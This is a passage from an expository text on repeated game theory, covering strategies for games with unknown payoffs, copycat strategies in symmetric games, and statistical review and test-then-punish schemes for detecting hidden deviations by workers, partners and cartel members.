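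An obvious approach is to try both actions from time to time and otherwise play the one that did better in the trials. Subert (1967), in *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature*, proved that a rule of this kind works if the opponent fixes the whole sequence of moves in advance. Before each stage, the player decides at random whether to run a test, with a probability that falls towards zero over time. In a test, the player picks an action at random. Otherwise, the player picks the action with the smallest total loss in the tests, where losses count for more if tests were rarer when they occurred. The player's average loss then approaches the average loss of the best single action against the actual frequencies of the opponent's moves.

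The player may never learn which game is being played. Subert gives two games in which one action is free and the other costs a dollar if a coin lands heads. In one game the free action is always the same, while in the other it depends on the opponent's move. If the opponent always makes the same move, the player can't tell the two games apart, but the rule does well in both.

However, this rule can earn a long-run average of 0 against a player 2 who watches and adapts. Outside the tests, player 1's choice follows from past results, so player 2 can predict it and answer top with right and bottom with left. Player 1 then gets 0 at all those stages, and the tests are too rare to raise the average. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) point out in *Gambling in a rigged casino* that any deterministic player has the same weakness, because an adversary can assign a low payoff to whichever action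 the player will choose next.

Player 1 therefore has to compare mixed actions and draw a new action at random at every stage. Test results alone can still be misleading. If player 2 can tell when player 1 is testing, they can play left during tests of "always top", making it look worth 3, and play right whenever player 1 relies on it.

### Tests that cost nothing in the limit

Baños's strategies use one mixture throughout each block of stages, and the blocks grow longer. For two actions, he found that block lengths of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on give a good rate of convergence. A simplified strategy with the same blocks shows why his theorem is plausible. Player 1 tests a list of mixtures in turn, in the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th blocks and so on. In all the remaining blocks, player 1 uses whichever tested mixture has the highest average payoff so far. This average covers every stage at which the mixture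 was used, including those outside the tests.

Suppose the list contains the mixture that chooses top with probability 1/4. Player 2 cannot foresee the draws, so the expected payoff is 3/4 whenever player 1 uses this mixture. The tests never stop, so by the law of large numbers the mixture's average payoff converges to 3/4, even if it did badly at first. After that, player 1 uses another mixture outside the tests only if that mixture's average is at least about 3/4.

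Player 2 can make "always top" look attractive, but only by giving player 1 a payoff of 3 when top is tested. Once player 2 switches to right, the average for top falls, and when it drops below 3/4, player 1 abandons top at the end of the block. Player 2 can therefore push a mixture's average well below 3/4 only within a single block, and each block's share of the stages played so far shrinks toward zero. The hundredth block, for instance, has 10,000 stages, about 3% of the 338,350 played by then.

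The tests affect player 1's average even less. In the first hundred blocks they take up 5,461 stages, or 1.6% of the total. If all of those stages had earned 0 instead of 3/4, the average would be only 0.012 lower. The tests' share of stages keeps falling, although the number of tests grows without limit.

Player 1 does not know that 1/4 belongs on the list. If the list contains only probabilities that are multiples of one tenth, the best of them is 3/10, which secures 0.7. Player 1 can get arbitrarily close to 3/4 by slowly adding finer mixtures to the list. This takes time, especially with many actions. With ten actions, 92,378 mixtures have probabilities that are all multiples of one tenth, and player 1 would have to test each of them repeatedly.

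Baños's own strategy is slow too. Auer and colleagues call both it and a later strategy by Nimrod Megiddo "extremely inefficient". Their own algorithm shifts probability towards actions that have given high payoffs, but always keeps some probability on every action so that the player doesn't miss a good one. The expected average payoff over $T$ stages falls short of the value by at most order $T^{-1/3}$. They derive this from a bound on regret, the shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight.

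### Players without a prior

Megiddo's strategy, published in *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played by Non-Bayesian Players* (1979), also makes the average payoff converge to the value of an entirely unknown game, as Baños's does. Megiddo placed the result within the theory of repeated games with incomplete information, but dropped the prior (the probabilities of the possible tables) that Aumann and Maschler gave the uninformed player. Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* (1997), describe a non-Bayesian player as one who forms no prior about how the opponent chooses or about their own payoff function.

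In Renault's example with two tables, player 1 can average 1/4 only because player 2 sees no payoffs. If player 2 did see them, player 1 could not win even once without revealing the table, so player 1's long-run average would be 0, the value of either table on its own. Player 2 needs no prior to hold player 1 to that average.

The guarantee is harder to obtain when actions also affect which game comes next. Kuminov and Tennenholtz (2008), in *As Safe As It Gets*, study games that move between states, each with its own payoff table. Trying an unfamiliar action can trap the player in a bad part of the game. Their model therefore includes a "reset" action, which has a payoff of zero and always returns the player to the start.

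The player in this model sees the current state and their own payoff, but not the opponent's action. Each row of the payoff table is one of the player's actions, and within a row every opposing action gives a different payoff. The player doesn't know which payoffs in different rows come from the same opposing action. Kuminov and Tennenholtz have the player test rows at random and count how often each payoff appears. Payoffs from the same opposing action turn up about equally often in every row, so payoffs with clearly different counts come from different opposing actions. If the opponent uses two actions about equally often, the counts cannot separate them, but then the player loses little by treating the two as one action with the average payoff. The algorithm comes close to the most the player could secure over a fixed number of stages between resets, and its running time grows only polynomially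 with the size of the game.

### Copying when payoffs are hidden

In the reverse case, player 1 sees every action of player 2 but never a payoff, and in general can learn nothing useful. Suppose player 1 earns 1 for top and 0 for bottom in one game, and the opposite in another, whatever player 2 does. Both games have value 1, but player 1 cannot tell which is being played, so no strategy secures more than 1/2 in both.

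Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Playing Games Without Observing Payoffs*, showed that symmetry removes the difficulty. Let $A(i,j)$ be player 1's payoff when player 1 plays $i$ and player 2 plays $j$. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same actions and $A(i,j) = -A(j,i)$, so the value is 0. If the pair $(i,j)$ occurs as often as $(j,i)$, their payoffs cancel, whatever they are, so player 1 can aim to balance these counts.

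Simple imitation does not achieve this. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who copies the opponent's last move loses every round after the first if the opponent always plays whatever beats their own previous move. Drawing moves according to the opponent's past frequencies fails too. The opponent can play rock for a long time, then paper for ten times as long, then scissors for ten times as long again, and so on. After each switch, the player still mostly plays the move that now loses, and the average loss is about 0.2 a round.

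The copycat strategy of Feldman and colleagues uses a table of imbalances. Let $c_t(i,j)$ be the number of times the pair $(i,j)$ has occurred before stage $t$, and let

$$D_t(i,j) = c_t(j,i) - c_t(i,j).$$

Player 1 treats $D_t$ as the payoff table and plays an optimal mixture for that game. For example, suppose player 1 opens with rock and the opponent with paper. Then the payoff in $D_t$ is −1 for rock against paper, +1 for paper against rock, and 0 for all other pairs. To play optimally at the next stage, player 1 must avoid rock and may play paper or scissors.

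The pretend game is itself symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is 0. Player 1's mixture therefore makes the expected value of $D_t(i,j)$ at least 0, whatever player 2 does. Now let $F_t$ be the sum of the squares of all entries of $D_t$. When an unequal pair $(i,j)$ occurs, $D_t(i,j)$ falls by 1 and $D_t(j,i)$ rises by 1, so

$$F_{t+1} - F_t = 2 - 4D_t(i,j).$$

When both players choose the same action, the imbalances don't change. The expected sum of squares therefore grows by at most 2 per stage and is at most $2T$ after $T$ stages. Individual imbalances are then typically of order $\sqrt{T}$ at most, which is small compared with $T$.

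The true payoffs now enter only through their size. Player 1's total payoff is $-\tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} D_{T+1}(i,j)A(i,j)$. With $n$ actions and payoffs between $-M$ and $M$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its absolute value by $\tfrac12 Mn\sqrt{F_{T+1}}$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(x(t))\right| \le \frac{nM}{\sqrt{2T}} .$$

In rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1, this is about 0.021 after 10,000 rounds. Feldman (2009) notes in *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games* that player 1 need not know the number of actions in advance.

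The same strategy equalizes the two players' long-run averages in symmetric games that are not zero-sum, because the payoff difference $A(i,j) - A(j,i)$ defines a symmetric zero-sum game. Tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, is a copycat strategy. It defects whenever the counts are uneven, as the pretend game requires. When the counts are even, every action is optimal in the pretend game, and tit-for-tat cooperates. With three or more actions, repeating the opponent's last move no longer evens the counts.

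The bound on the average payoff holds in both directions, so a copycat does not win much either, however badly the opponent plays. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) shows that player 1 can do much better against some predictable opponents in games with only wins, ties and losses, where every action beats some action and loses to another. Suppose the opponent always plays a best response to player 1's previous action. Player 1 can try all $n$ actions once and learn from the replies an action that beats each one. From stage $n+2$ on, player 1 can predict the opponent's move and win every time by playing the action that beats it.

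Predicting the opponent is not enough. Blum and Dutz construct two six-action games in which the opponent's observed behaviour is the same. If player 1 plays best responses for the wrong game, they lose two rounds out of every three and tie the third, and they never see anything that contradicts the payoff table they assumed.

### Copying in games with changing states

*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2026) extends the copycat to zero-sum Markov games, in which the current state and both players' actions determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The game lasts $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and every episode starts from the same state. Player 1 sees the states and actions but doesn't know the payoffs or the transition probabilities.

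Their basic condition is that every state is a symmetric zero-sum game on its own, though the transitions need not be symmetric. Player 1 can keep a separate table of imbalances for each state and play the copycat strategy there. The opponent may be able to steer the game towards particular states, but no state offers a lasting advantage. Each episode raises the expected sum of squared imbalances across all $|S|$ tables by at most $2H$, so the total payoff stays within order $n\sqrt{T|S|H}$ of zero. Ablin and Cohen prove that no strategy can improve on this order in general.

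Ablin and Cohen also consider conditions on whole policies. One requires the expected total payoff to change sign whenever the players swap policies that depend only on the current state. Single states may still favour one player under this condition, but Ablin and Cohen prove that any such advantage can be moved back into the payoff of the step that led to the state. This leaves a game that is symmetric state by state, so the original copycat strategy still works. If the sign must also change for policies that depend on the whole history, then once the players have chosen different actions, nothing they do later affects the expected remaining payoff.

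### Safety without cooperation

These strategies protect a player from the worst that others can do, but they do not lead to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, Baños's theorem guarantees player 1 an average of at least 1, which always defecting also guarantees. Two players who defect forever both meet this guarantee, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Copying ensures equal payoffs, but against a permanent defector it also yields only 1.

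Feldman and colleagues obtain cooperation in symmetric games by adding an agreed protocol. The informed player knows which pair of actions $(i,j)$ gives the largest total payoff and alternates between $i$ and $j$. The uninformed player copies the informed player's previous move, so play alternates between $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$, and each player averages half of the largest total. If the informed player departs from the pattern, the uninformed player switches to the copycat strategy. This equalizes their average payoffs, so the informed player can get no more than the half that the protocol gives. If the uninformed player departs, the informed player holds them to their minmax level. These strategies form an approximate learning equilibrium: whatever the payoff table, neither player can gain more than a little by switching to another algorithm. Both players must see each other's actions so that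 either can notice a departure at once.

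## From 1979: detecting hidden actions with statistical tests

In many relationships, one party cannot tell at once whether the other has broken an agreement, because results depend on luck as well as effort. An employer who sees only sales cannot judge from one day's results whether a salesperson worked hard, since a diligent one may lose a customer and an idle one may land an order. Grim trigger is useless here because even a diligent salesperson eventually has a bad day, and the employer would then punish them forever.

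In *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, Rubinstein (1979) considered a court that can't tell whether a taxpayer left income off a tax return through fraud or forgetfulness. If the case arises only once, the court must either punish innocent people or let everyone offend freely, but if it arises every year, the court can look at the taxpayer's record.

Two other papers applied the same idea to business. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, studied a principal who pays an agent for work but cannot see the agent's effort. In a long enough finite game, they can nearly sustain any efficient agreement that both prefer to the one-shot equilibrium, provided they ignore very small gains. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, studied an insurer whose customers have no reason to take care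 once they are fully covered. In both papers, one side compares the other's long record of results with what honest behaviour would produce, and punishes only if the record is too poor.

### Reviewing a hundred trials

Suppose a worker succeeds at a task with probability 0.8 when making an effort and 0.5 when shirking. The employer counts the successes in 100 trials and starts a punishment if there are fewer than 70. An honest worker averages 80 successes with a standard deviation of 4, so a count below 70 is rare but possible. The binomial distribution gives the chances, shown here for workers who shirk a fixed number of times:

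| Trials shirked | Expected successes | Chance of failing the review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 77 | 4% |
| 20 | 74 | 14% |
| 33 | 70.1 | 44% |
| 100 | 50 | 99.996% |

An honest worker fails about one review in 165 (a false alarm), and a worker who always shirks passes about one in 25,000 (a missed deviation). The test is much weaker against occasional shirking. A worker who shirks in ten trials passes 96% of the time.

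Whether the worker gains by shirking depends on the punishment. Suppose that during a review the worker earns 2 per stage by working and 3 by shirking. After a failed review, the two sides play the one-shot equilibrium for 300 stages, which gives the worker 1 per stage, and then a new review begins. The worker's long-run average is the expected total payoff from one review and any punishment after it, divided by their expected combined length. This average is 1.98 for a worker who never shirks, 1.99 for one who shirks 10 times per review, 1.84 for one who shirks 20 times, and 1.5 for one who always shirks. Shirking 10 times is therefore hardly better than never shirking.

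But a worker can do better than any fixed schedule by working until the seventieth success, which comes on average after 87.5 trials, and then doing nothing until the next review. They fail the review no more often than an honest worker and average about 2.10. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, points out this weakness and also notes that a worker who has fallen hopelessly behind has no reason to try. He suggests that the principal could share the proceeds of further successes with the worker, or make the punishment longer the further the worker falls short.

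### Longer reviews and narrower margins

Radner calls this arrangement a review strategy and describes it by three numbers: the length of the review $R$, the margin of error $B$ and the length of the punishment $M$. In the example, $R = 100$, $B = 10$ and $M = 300$, and the worker passes with at least $0.8R - B$ successes.

A short calculation limits the gain from every kind of shirking, including well-timed shirking. Let $K$ be the expected number of trials shirked in a review and $\varphi$ the chance of failing it. Each shirked trial lowers the expected number of successes by 0.3, and a worker who passes must have at least $0.8R - B$, so

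$$0.8R - 0.3K \;\ge\; (1-\varphi)(0.8R - B), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad K \;\le\; \tfrac{10}{3}(1-\varphi)B + \tfrac{8}{3}\varphi R .$$

Compared with earning 2 throughout, the worker gains 1 for every trial shirked and loses 1 at every stage of punishment. With $M = 3R$, the expected net gain over one review and its possible punishment is $K - 3\varphi R$, which is at most $\tfrac{10}{3}B$. The worker therefore gains at most $\tfrac{10}{3}B/R$ per stage. For 100 trials with a margin of 10, this bound is 1/3.

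The employer can reduce the worker's possible gain by lengthening the review and widening the margin by a smaller proportion. With 10,000 trials and a margin of 200, the worker needs 7,800 successes. The worker can gain at most 0.07 per stage, and coasting after the last required success gains only about 0.025. Honest workers are also safer, because the standard deviation of their successes is 40. They fail only if their total is more than five standard deviations below the expected number, which happens less than once in a million reviews.

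Both errors shrink because luck averages out over a long review. The typical deviation in the number of successes grows like $\sqrt{R}$, and the room for shirking depends on $B/R$. Radner therefore makes $B$ proportional to $R^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, so that the margin $B$ grows faster than the typical deviation while $B/R$ approaches zero.

If all reviews have the same length, honest workers still fail a constant fraction of them. Players who care only about their long-run average payoffs can avoid this by making each review somewhat longer than the one before. The fraction of time lost to false alarms and the gain from shirking then both tend to 0.

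The employer also needs a reason to stick to the plan. A worker with many early successes can slack off for the rest of the review, so the employer may want to end it early and stop paying the agreed wage. If the employer does this in Radner's equilibrium, the worker responds by acting only in their own short-run interest for a long time. The worker can see the wage, so they don't need a statistical test to tell whether the employer has deviated.

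### Keeping a running record

Rubinstein's court has no review dates. It keeps a running record of each individual and narrows the margin as the record grows. If an honest person commits the offence by accident with probability $\alpha$, the court punishes a new offence only if the past frequency of offences exceeds $\alpha + \alpha_t$, where

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{2k\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln\ln t}{t}}, \qquad k > 1 .$$

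For example, if one honest tax return in ten contains a mistake and $k = 1.1$, the court accepts mistakes in up to 15.5% of returns after 100 years and 10.7% after 10,000.

The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the average of independent random events can stray from its expected value. With probability 1, an honest person's frequency of accidents eventually stays below the limit, so the court punishes them only finitely often. If the margin were 0, their record would exceed the limit by chance again and again. With a fixed margin $\varepsilon$, people could add deliberate offences at a rate of $\varepsilon/2$ and still be punished only finitely often.

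With the shrinking margin, persistent offending does not raise an individual's long-run average payoff above the honest level. If the average exceeds that level by more than a small amount, the individual must have a bad record, so the court is punishing offences. Rubinstein shows that each further stage then lowers the average by at least $\alpha/(t+1)$. These reductions form a harmonic series, which diverges, so the average always comes back down.

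In Rubinstein's game, every deliberate offence is recorded, but in Rubinstein and Yaari's insurance problem, negligence is harder to detect because a careless owner may have a year without damage. The insurer offers a no-claims discount. It charges a low premium if the owner's average past claim is at most the expected damage under proper care plus a margin that shrinks over time. Otherwise, the premium is so high that the owner would rather go uninsured. In the long run, this makes the owner take proper care every year, although the insurer never observes it.

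The high premium ends as soon as the record is back within bounds, whereas in Radner's 1981 strategies punishment lasts until the end of the game. Rubinstein and Yaari consider the discount closer to what real insurers do. They also assume that the insurer announces a strategy at the start and keeps to it, so they do not have to check whether keeping to it is in the insurer's interest.

In both models, a deviation counts as profitable if, with positive probability, its running average payoff exceeds that of honest play by some fixed amount infinitely often. The results hold even though this criterion, which corresponds to the upper limit of the averages rather than the lower one, makes it easier for a deviation to count as profitable.

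### When two partners share the blame

Only the worker acts in secret when the employer's wage offers are visible, but in a partnership both sides do. In *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, Radner (1986) proved that partners who care about long-run averages can still achieve efficiency when they see only a common result, such as output or profit. In *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) described a partnership that stays inefficient under every discount factor below 1.

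In their example, the two partners choose efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the project succeeds with probability $a_1 + a_2$, up to a maximum of 1. Success pays each partner 1, and effort costs partner $i$ $q a_i^2$, with $q = 2.8$. If they play only once, each partner ignores the benefit of effort to the other, chooses effort $1/(2q) \approx 0.18$ and gets $3/(4q) \approx 0.27$. If both doubled their effort to $1/q \approx 0.36$, each would get about 0.36, the most they can each get with equal efforts.

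To sustain higher effort in the repeated game, failure must have a future cost. Let $v$ be the highest average payoff per partner in any equilibrium. Let $x$ and $y$ be the partners' payoffs from the next stage on, after a success and after a failure. Neither can exceed $v$, because the rest of the game is itself in equilibrium. The future cost of a failure, in units of one stage's payoff, is

$$w = \frac{\delta (x - y)}{1 - \delta} .$$

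If both partners choose effort $a$, a little more effort from one of them brings a benefit of $1 + w$ per unit, at a cost of $2qa$. They choose $a$ only if the two are equal, so $w = 2qa - 1$. Honest partners still fail with probability $1 - 2a$ and then bear the future cost. Since $x \le v$, this gives

$$v \;\le\; 2a - qa^2 - (1-2a)\,w \;=\; 1 - 2qa + 3qa^2 .$$

At the efficient effort, $w = 1$ and the project fails 29% of the time. The punishments therefore reduce the payoff from 0.36 to 0.07, which is worse than never cooperating.

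The bound does not depend on $\delta$. More patient partners need a smaller drop in future payoffs to make them work, but they also care more about each drop, and the two effects cancel. The bound is highest at $a = 1/2$, where it equals $1 - q/4 = 0.30$. At this effort the project always succeeds unless somebody shirks, so honest partners are never punished, but they work too hard. Radner, Myerson and Maskin show that unequal efforts do not raise the average above 0.30 either, and that sufficiently patient partners reach this level by working at $a = 1/2$ until the first failure and at the one-shot level forever after.

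A principal and an agent can avoid this loss even with discounting, because Radner's review strategies bring them as close to efficiency as desired once both are patient enough. As Radner and colleagues explain, the principal can gain what the agent loses after a bad result, so the total need not fall. In the partnership, a failure does not reveal who shirked, so both partners must be worse off after a failure than after a success, and nobody receives what they lose.

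With long-run averages, the partners only need to deter shirking that takes up a lasting share of the stages. They can do this by reviewing their joint record over longer and longer periods. Honest partners fail these reviews more and more rarely, so the average payoff they lose when both are punished tends to 0. A partner can still shirk a little when the record is good, but the gain per stage also tends to 0.

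Under discounting, that small gain never fully disappears, and an exact equilibrium must rule it out. If patient partners passed up very small gains, as in Radner's finite games, long reviews would bring them close to efficiency under discounting too.

### Signals that identify the culprit

Edward Green and Robert Porter had studied a similar problem in 1984 in a model of cartels. Firms agree to restrict output but see only the market price, which also depends on random demand. When the price falls too low, they start a price war for a fixed time. Price wars therefore happen even though no firm has cheated, but without them the firms would have no reason to keep to the agreement.

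The bound on the partnership used the fact that every continuation of an equilibrium is again an equilibrium. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) turned this into a general method. It splits each payoff combination into a current payoff, with weight $1-\delta$, and promised future payoffs that depend on the signal, with weight $\delta$. The promises must make the current actions optimal. A bounded set of payoffs is self-generating if the players can obtain every point in it using only promises from the same set. All points in such a set are equilibrium payoffs, and the largest such set contains every equilibrium payoff.

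The method applies to perfect public equilibria. Contou-Carrère and Tomala explain that in these equilibria players condition only on the public signals, and their strategies remain in equilibrium after every sequence of signals. The method does not carry over directly to private signals, because players may then disagree about what has happened.

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin used it in 1994 to show when patient players can avoid the partnership's loss. Suppose the partners' product can be good, late or faulty. If both partners work, the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If only partner 1 shirks, they become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and if only partner 2 shirks, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. A late product therefore suggests that partner 1 shirked, and a faulty one suggests that partner 2 did.

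The partners can now shift an amount $\tau$ of future payoff from partner 1 to partner 2 after a late product, and the other way after a faulty one. These shifts never change the total, and they cancel on average if both partners work. If partner 1 shirks, they lose $0.3\tau$ in expected future payoff. If shirking gains them 1 today, they have no incentive to shirk as long as $0.3\,\delta\tau \ge 1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.99$, a shift of 0.034 is enough, and the required shift tends to 0 as the partners become more patient.

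Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's condition, pairwise identifiability, requires signals that distinguish one player's deviations from another's. The standard version uses a list for each of the two players, with a row of signal probabilities for each of that player's actions while everyone else's actions are held fixed. If the players have $m_1$ and $m_2$ actions, the two lists together must contain $m_1 + m_2 - 1$ linearly independent rows. The requirement is one less than the total number of rows because both lists include the row for the agreed actions. For two players with two actions each, the condition requires three independent rows, which is impossible if the only signals are success and failure.

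Patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above the minmax levels if the signals reveal each player's own deviations and the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Statistical tests cannot detect a switch between actions that produce the same signal probabilities, so no such result is possible for those actions.

### Building tests into strategies

The method of self-generating sets can be used to prove that equilibria exist, but it gives players no rule for when to suspect a deviation. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) construct strategies from explicit statistical tests. They compare this approach to anti-doping, where authorities track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions when natural variation can no longer plausibly explain them.

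In their discounted games, players agree on mixed actions and see every action taken, but not the probabilities behind it. If a player is supposed to cooperate with probability 0.8, a single defection doesn't prove a deviation, but a long run of defections suggests one. When a statistical test gives enough evidence against any player, all players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game. These strategies can therefore sustain only payoffs at least as high as those in this equilibrium, which may be well above the minmax level.

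The first version tests after every round and uses the whole record. It compares the agreed probabilities $p$ with estimates $\hat p_s$ based on the actions before round $s$, and multiplies the ratios for the actions $A_s$ that the player actually took:

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{\hat p_s(A_s)}{p(A_s)} .$$

The estimates start with equal probabilities for all actions. If the player keeps to the agreement, the expected value of $E_t$ never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $E_t$ ever reaches a level $c$ is at most $1/c$, however long the game lasts. With $n$ players, setting $c = n/\gamma$ keeps the total probability of a false punishment to at most $\gamma$.

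For two players and $\gamma = 0.05$, the threshold is 40. If the player in the example has cooperated in 19 of 24 rounds, $E_t$ is about 0.2. If they have cooperated in only 12, it is about 53, and punishment begins. Capitaine and colleagues prove that the expected time to detection is finite for any player whose probabilities always differ from the agreed ones by at least a given amount. Lowering $\gamma$ makes detection slower, so the players must be more patient.

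The proof covers only deviations that use the same probabilities throughout. A player can do better by first building up a good record. After 1,000 rounds with 80% cooperation, a player who switches to 50% cooperation typically escapes detection for about 180 rounds, compared with about 24 for a player who cooperates at 50% from the start. For the same reason, the strategies need not be optimal after every history. Even against constant deviations they form only an approximate Nash equilibrium, because honest players run a small risk of being punished by mistake and the test may never detect very small deviations.

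The second version is closer to Radner's reviews. The players divide the game into batches of $L$ rounds, compare each player's frequencies in the batch with the agreed ones, and then start afresh, so players cannot rely on a good record in the next batch. Passing the test limits how far a player's actions in that batch can differ from the agreed proportions. Players can still move the most profitable actions to the beginning of the batch, but they gain little from this if they are patient. The strategies are approximately optimal against all deviations, and after all but a small fraction of histories.

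The disadvantage is that false alarms accumulate. Suppose two players with two actions each use batches of 1,000 rounds and allow each frequency to be off by less than 0.1. By Capitaine and colleagues' bound, the chance of a false alarm is less than two in 100 million per batch. But there are infinitely many batches, each with the same chance of a false alarm, so honest players will eventually punish each other with probability 1.

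Under discounting, a false alarm does little harm if it is likely to happen only in the distant future. The chance of a false alarm per batch must be small compared with $1-\delta^L$, so more patient players need a more reliable test. Under the long-run average, even a late false alarm would lower the players' averages to the punishment level, because the punishment is permanent. With the first version, honest players keep the agreed average forever with probability at least $1-\gamma$.

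## 1989 to 1992: which payoffs survive deviations that leave no trace

Other players cannot detect a player's switch to another action if it leaves their signals unchanged and the player loses no information by switching. Between 1989 and 1992, Ehud Lehrer worked out how much of the folk theorem still holds in games that allow such switches. In his model, player $i$ receives the deterministic signal $Q_i(x(t))$ after stage $t$. The players care about long-run average payoffs, and how much of the theorem holds depends on which limit they use to define the average.

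### Deviations within a class

The simplest case is semi-standard monitoring, where all players learn only the class of each player's action. Lehrer treated it in *Nash equilibria of n-player repeated games with semi-standard information* (1990). The following game comes from Contou-Carrère and Tomala, with the actions renamed. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column. After each stage, both players learn the letters of both actions, but not whether the other player's action had a prime. A and A′ therefore form one class and B and B′ another, and the columns are grouped the same way.

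| | L | L′ | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | **3**, **4** | **1**, 3 | 3, **2** | 1, 1 |
| **A′** | −1, **1** | 0, 0 | **4**, **2** | **3**, 0 |
| **B** | **2**, 1 | −1, **2** | **5**, **0** | **1**, −1 |
| **B′** | −1, **1** | **4**, 0 | −1, **1** | 0, 0 |

Player 1's payoff comes first. A payoff is in bold where the player who receives it cannot raise it by adding or dropping the prime.

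Suppose the players agree on (A, R), which gives them payoffs of 3 and 2. Player 1 can switch to A′ and earn 4. Player 2 sees the letter A either way, so has no reason to react. At (B, R), player 2 earns 0 and could earn 2 by switching to L′, but the letter would then change from R to L and player 1 could start a punishment. The only switch player 1 would not notice is to R′, which gives player 2 even less.

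Let $C_1$ be the set of profiles from which player 1 cannot gain without changing the signal, and $C_2$ the corresponding set for player 2. Three profiles belong to both sets: (A, L), (A′, R) and (B, R), with payoffs (3, 4), (4, 2) and (5, 0). Only (A, L) is an equilibrium of the stage game.

For simplicity, we assume for now that nobody randomises. Player 2 can then hold player 1's payoff to 3 by playing L, and player 1 can hold player 2's payoff to 1 by playing B′. The feasible and individually rational payoffs form a triangle with corners (3, 1), (3, 4) and (4.5, 1). Under perfect monitoring, the players could sustain every payoff in this triangle. The three profiles that belong to both $C_1$ and $C_2$ have payoffs on the line containing the triangle's sloping side.

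### Why the two limits disagree

In both upper and lower equilibria, the players' average payoffs converge if everyone follows the equilibrium strategies. In an upper equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating when the gain is measured by the upper limit of that player's average payoffs. A lower equilibrium requires this only for the lower limit, which is never larger, so every upper equilibrium is also a lower one.

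Let $h_1(T)$ be the share of the first $T$ stages at which the agreed profile lies outside $C_1$. At each of these stages player 1 can gain at least 1 by adding or dropping the prime, and player 2 notices nothing. Deviating at all of them therefore raises player 1's average over $T$ stages by at least $h_1(T)$. The same holds for player 2 and $h_2(T)$.

In an upper equilibrium both $h_1(T)$ and $h_2(T)$ must tend to 0. Nearly all stages then use profiles that belong to both $C_1$ and $C_2$, so the only possible long-run payoffs are weighted averages of (3, 4), (4, 2) and (5, 0), which form the sloping side of the triangle. The players can sustain every point on this side by cycling through the three profiles and punishing any wrong letter.

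In a lower equilibrium, $h_1(T)$ and $h_2(T)$ each only have to keep returning close to 0, and not necessarily at the same time. The players can therefore alternate between phases in which player 1 cannot gain from an undetectable deviation and phases in which player 2 cannot.

The payoffs (3, 2), for example, lie well below the sloping side. Block $k$ runs from just after stage $(k-1)!$ to stage $k!$. In even-numbered blocks the players alternate between (A, L) and (A′, R′), which are both in $C_1$ and pay (3, 4) and (3, 0). In odd-numbered blocks they repeat (A, R), which is in $C_2$ and pays (3, 2). Both kinds of block average (3, 2). If a player ever shows a wrong letter, the other switches permanently to the minmax punishment.

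Player 1 can secretly play A′ in the odd-numbered blocks and earn 4 instead of 3. Block 11 makes up ten elevenths of the stages so far, so player 1's average rises to about 3.92 by stage 11!. Block 12 is eleven times as long as everything before it, and player 1 can't gain undetected there, so the average falls to about 3.08 by its end. Each later block makes up an even larger share of the stages so far, and the averages end up swinging between 3 and 4. Their lower limit is 3, the same as player 1 gets by keeping to the agreement. Player 2 can gain in the even-numbered blocks, but the average falls back in the odd-numbered ones in the same way.

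With similar phases the players can sustain the entire triangle. So in this game the hidden primes remove no payoffs under the lower limit, but under the upper limit they remove all except those on one side of the triangle.

Player 1 seems unlikely to pass up the deviation. A player who expected the game to end around stage 11! would gain 0.92 per stage from it, and equally favourable horizons recur forever, although they carry no weight in the lower limit. These strategies are therefore not even approximate equilibria of long finite games, and they do not meet the uniform criterion.

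Banach limits rule them out too, because they are additive. If a Banach limit $L$ gives the value of a stream of averages, an equilibrium requires $L(h_1) = 0$ and $L(h_2) = 0$. The share of stages outside $C_1 \cap C_2$ is at most $h_1 + h_2$, so $L$ assigns it 0 as well, and the payoffs again lie on the sloping side. Lehrer showed that under semi-standard monitoring in general, any Banach limit gives the same set of payoffs as the upper limit.

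### The theorem for classes of actions

When players may randomise, a mixed profile $x$ belongs to $C_i$ if player $i$ has no better mixed action that gives each class the same probability. Sorin states Lehrer's result for any number of players. Write $u(C)$ for the payoffs from the profiles in a set $C$, "conv" for the set of all weighted averages, and $IR$ for the individually rational payoffs. Then

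$$E_{\text{upper}} = \operatorname{conv} u\Big(\bigcap_i C_i\Big) \cap IR, \qquad E_{\text{lower}} = \bigcap_i \operatorname{conv} u(C_i) \cap IR .$$

Upper and lower equilibria differ in the order of the two operations. For an upper equilibrium, the players must average over profiles that are safe for everyone at once, whereas for a lower equilibrium, each player needs a separate way of averaging to the same payoffs.

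Splitting the classes more finely leaves fewer deviations unseen, so each set either grows or stays the same. When every class contains a single action, each $C_i$ contains all profiles, and both formulas reduce to the folk theorem.

### Players who see nothing

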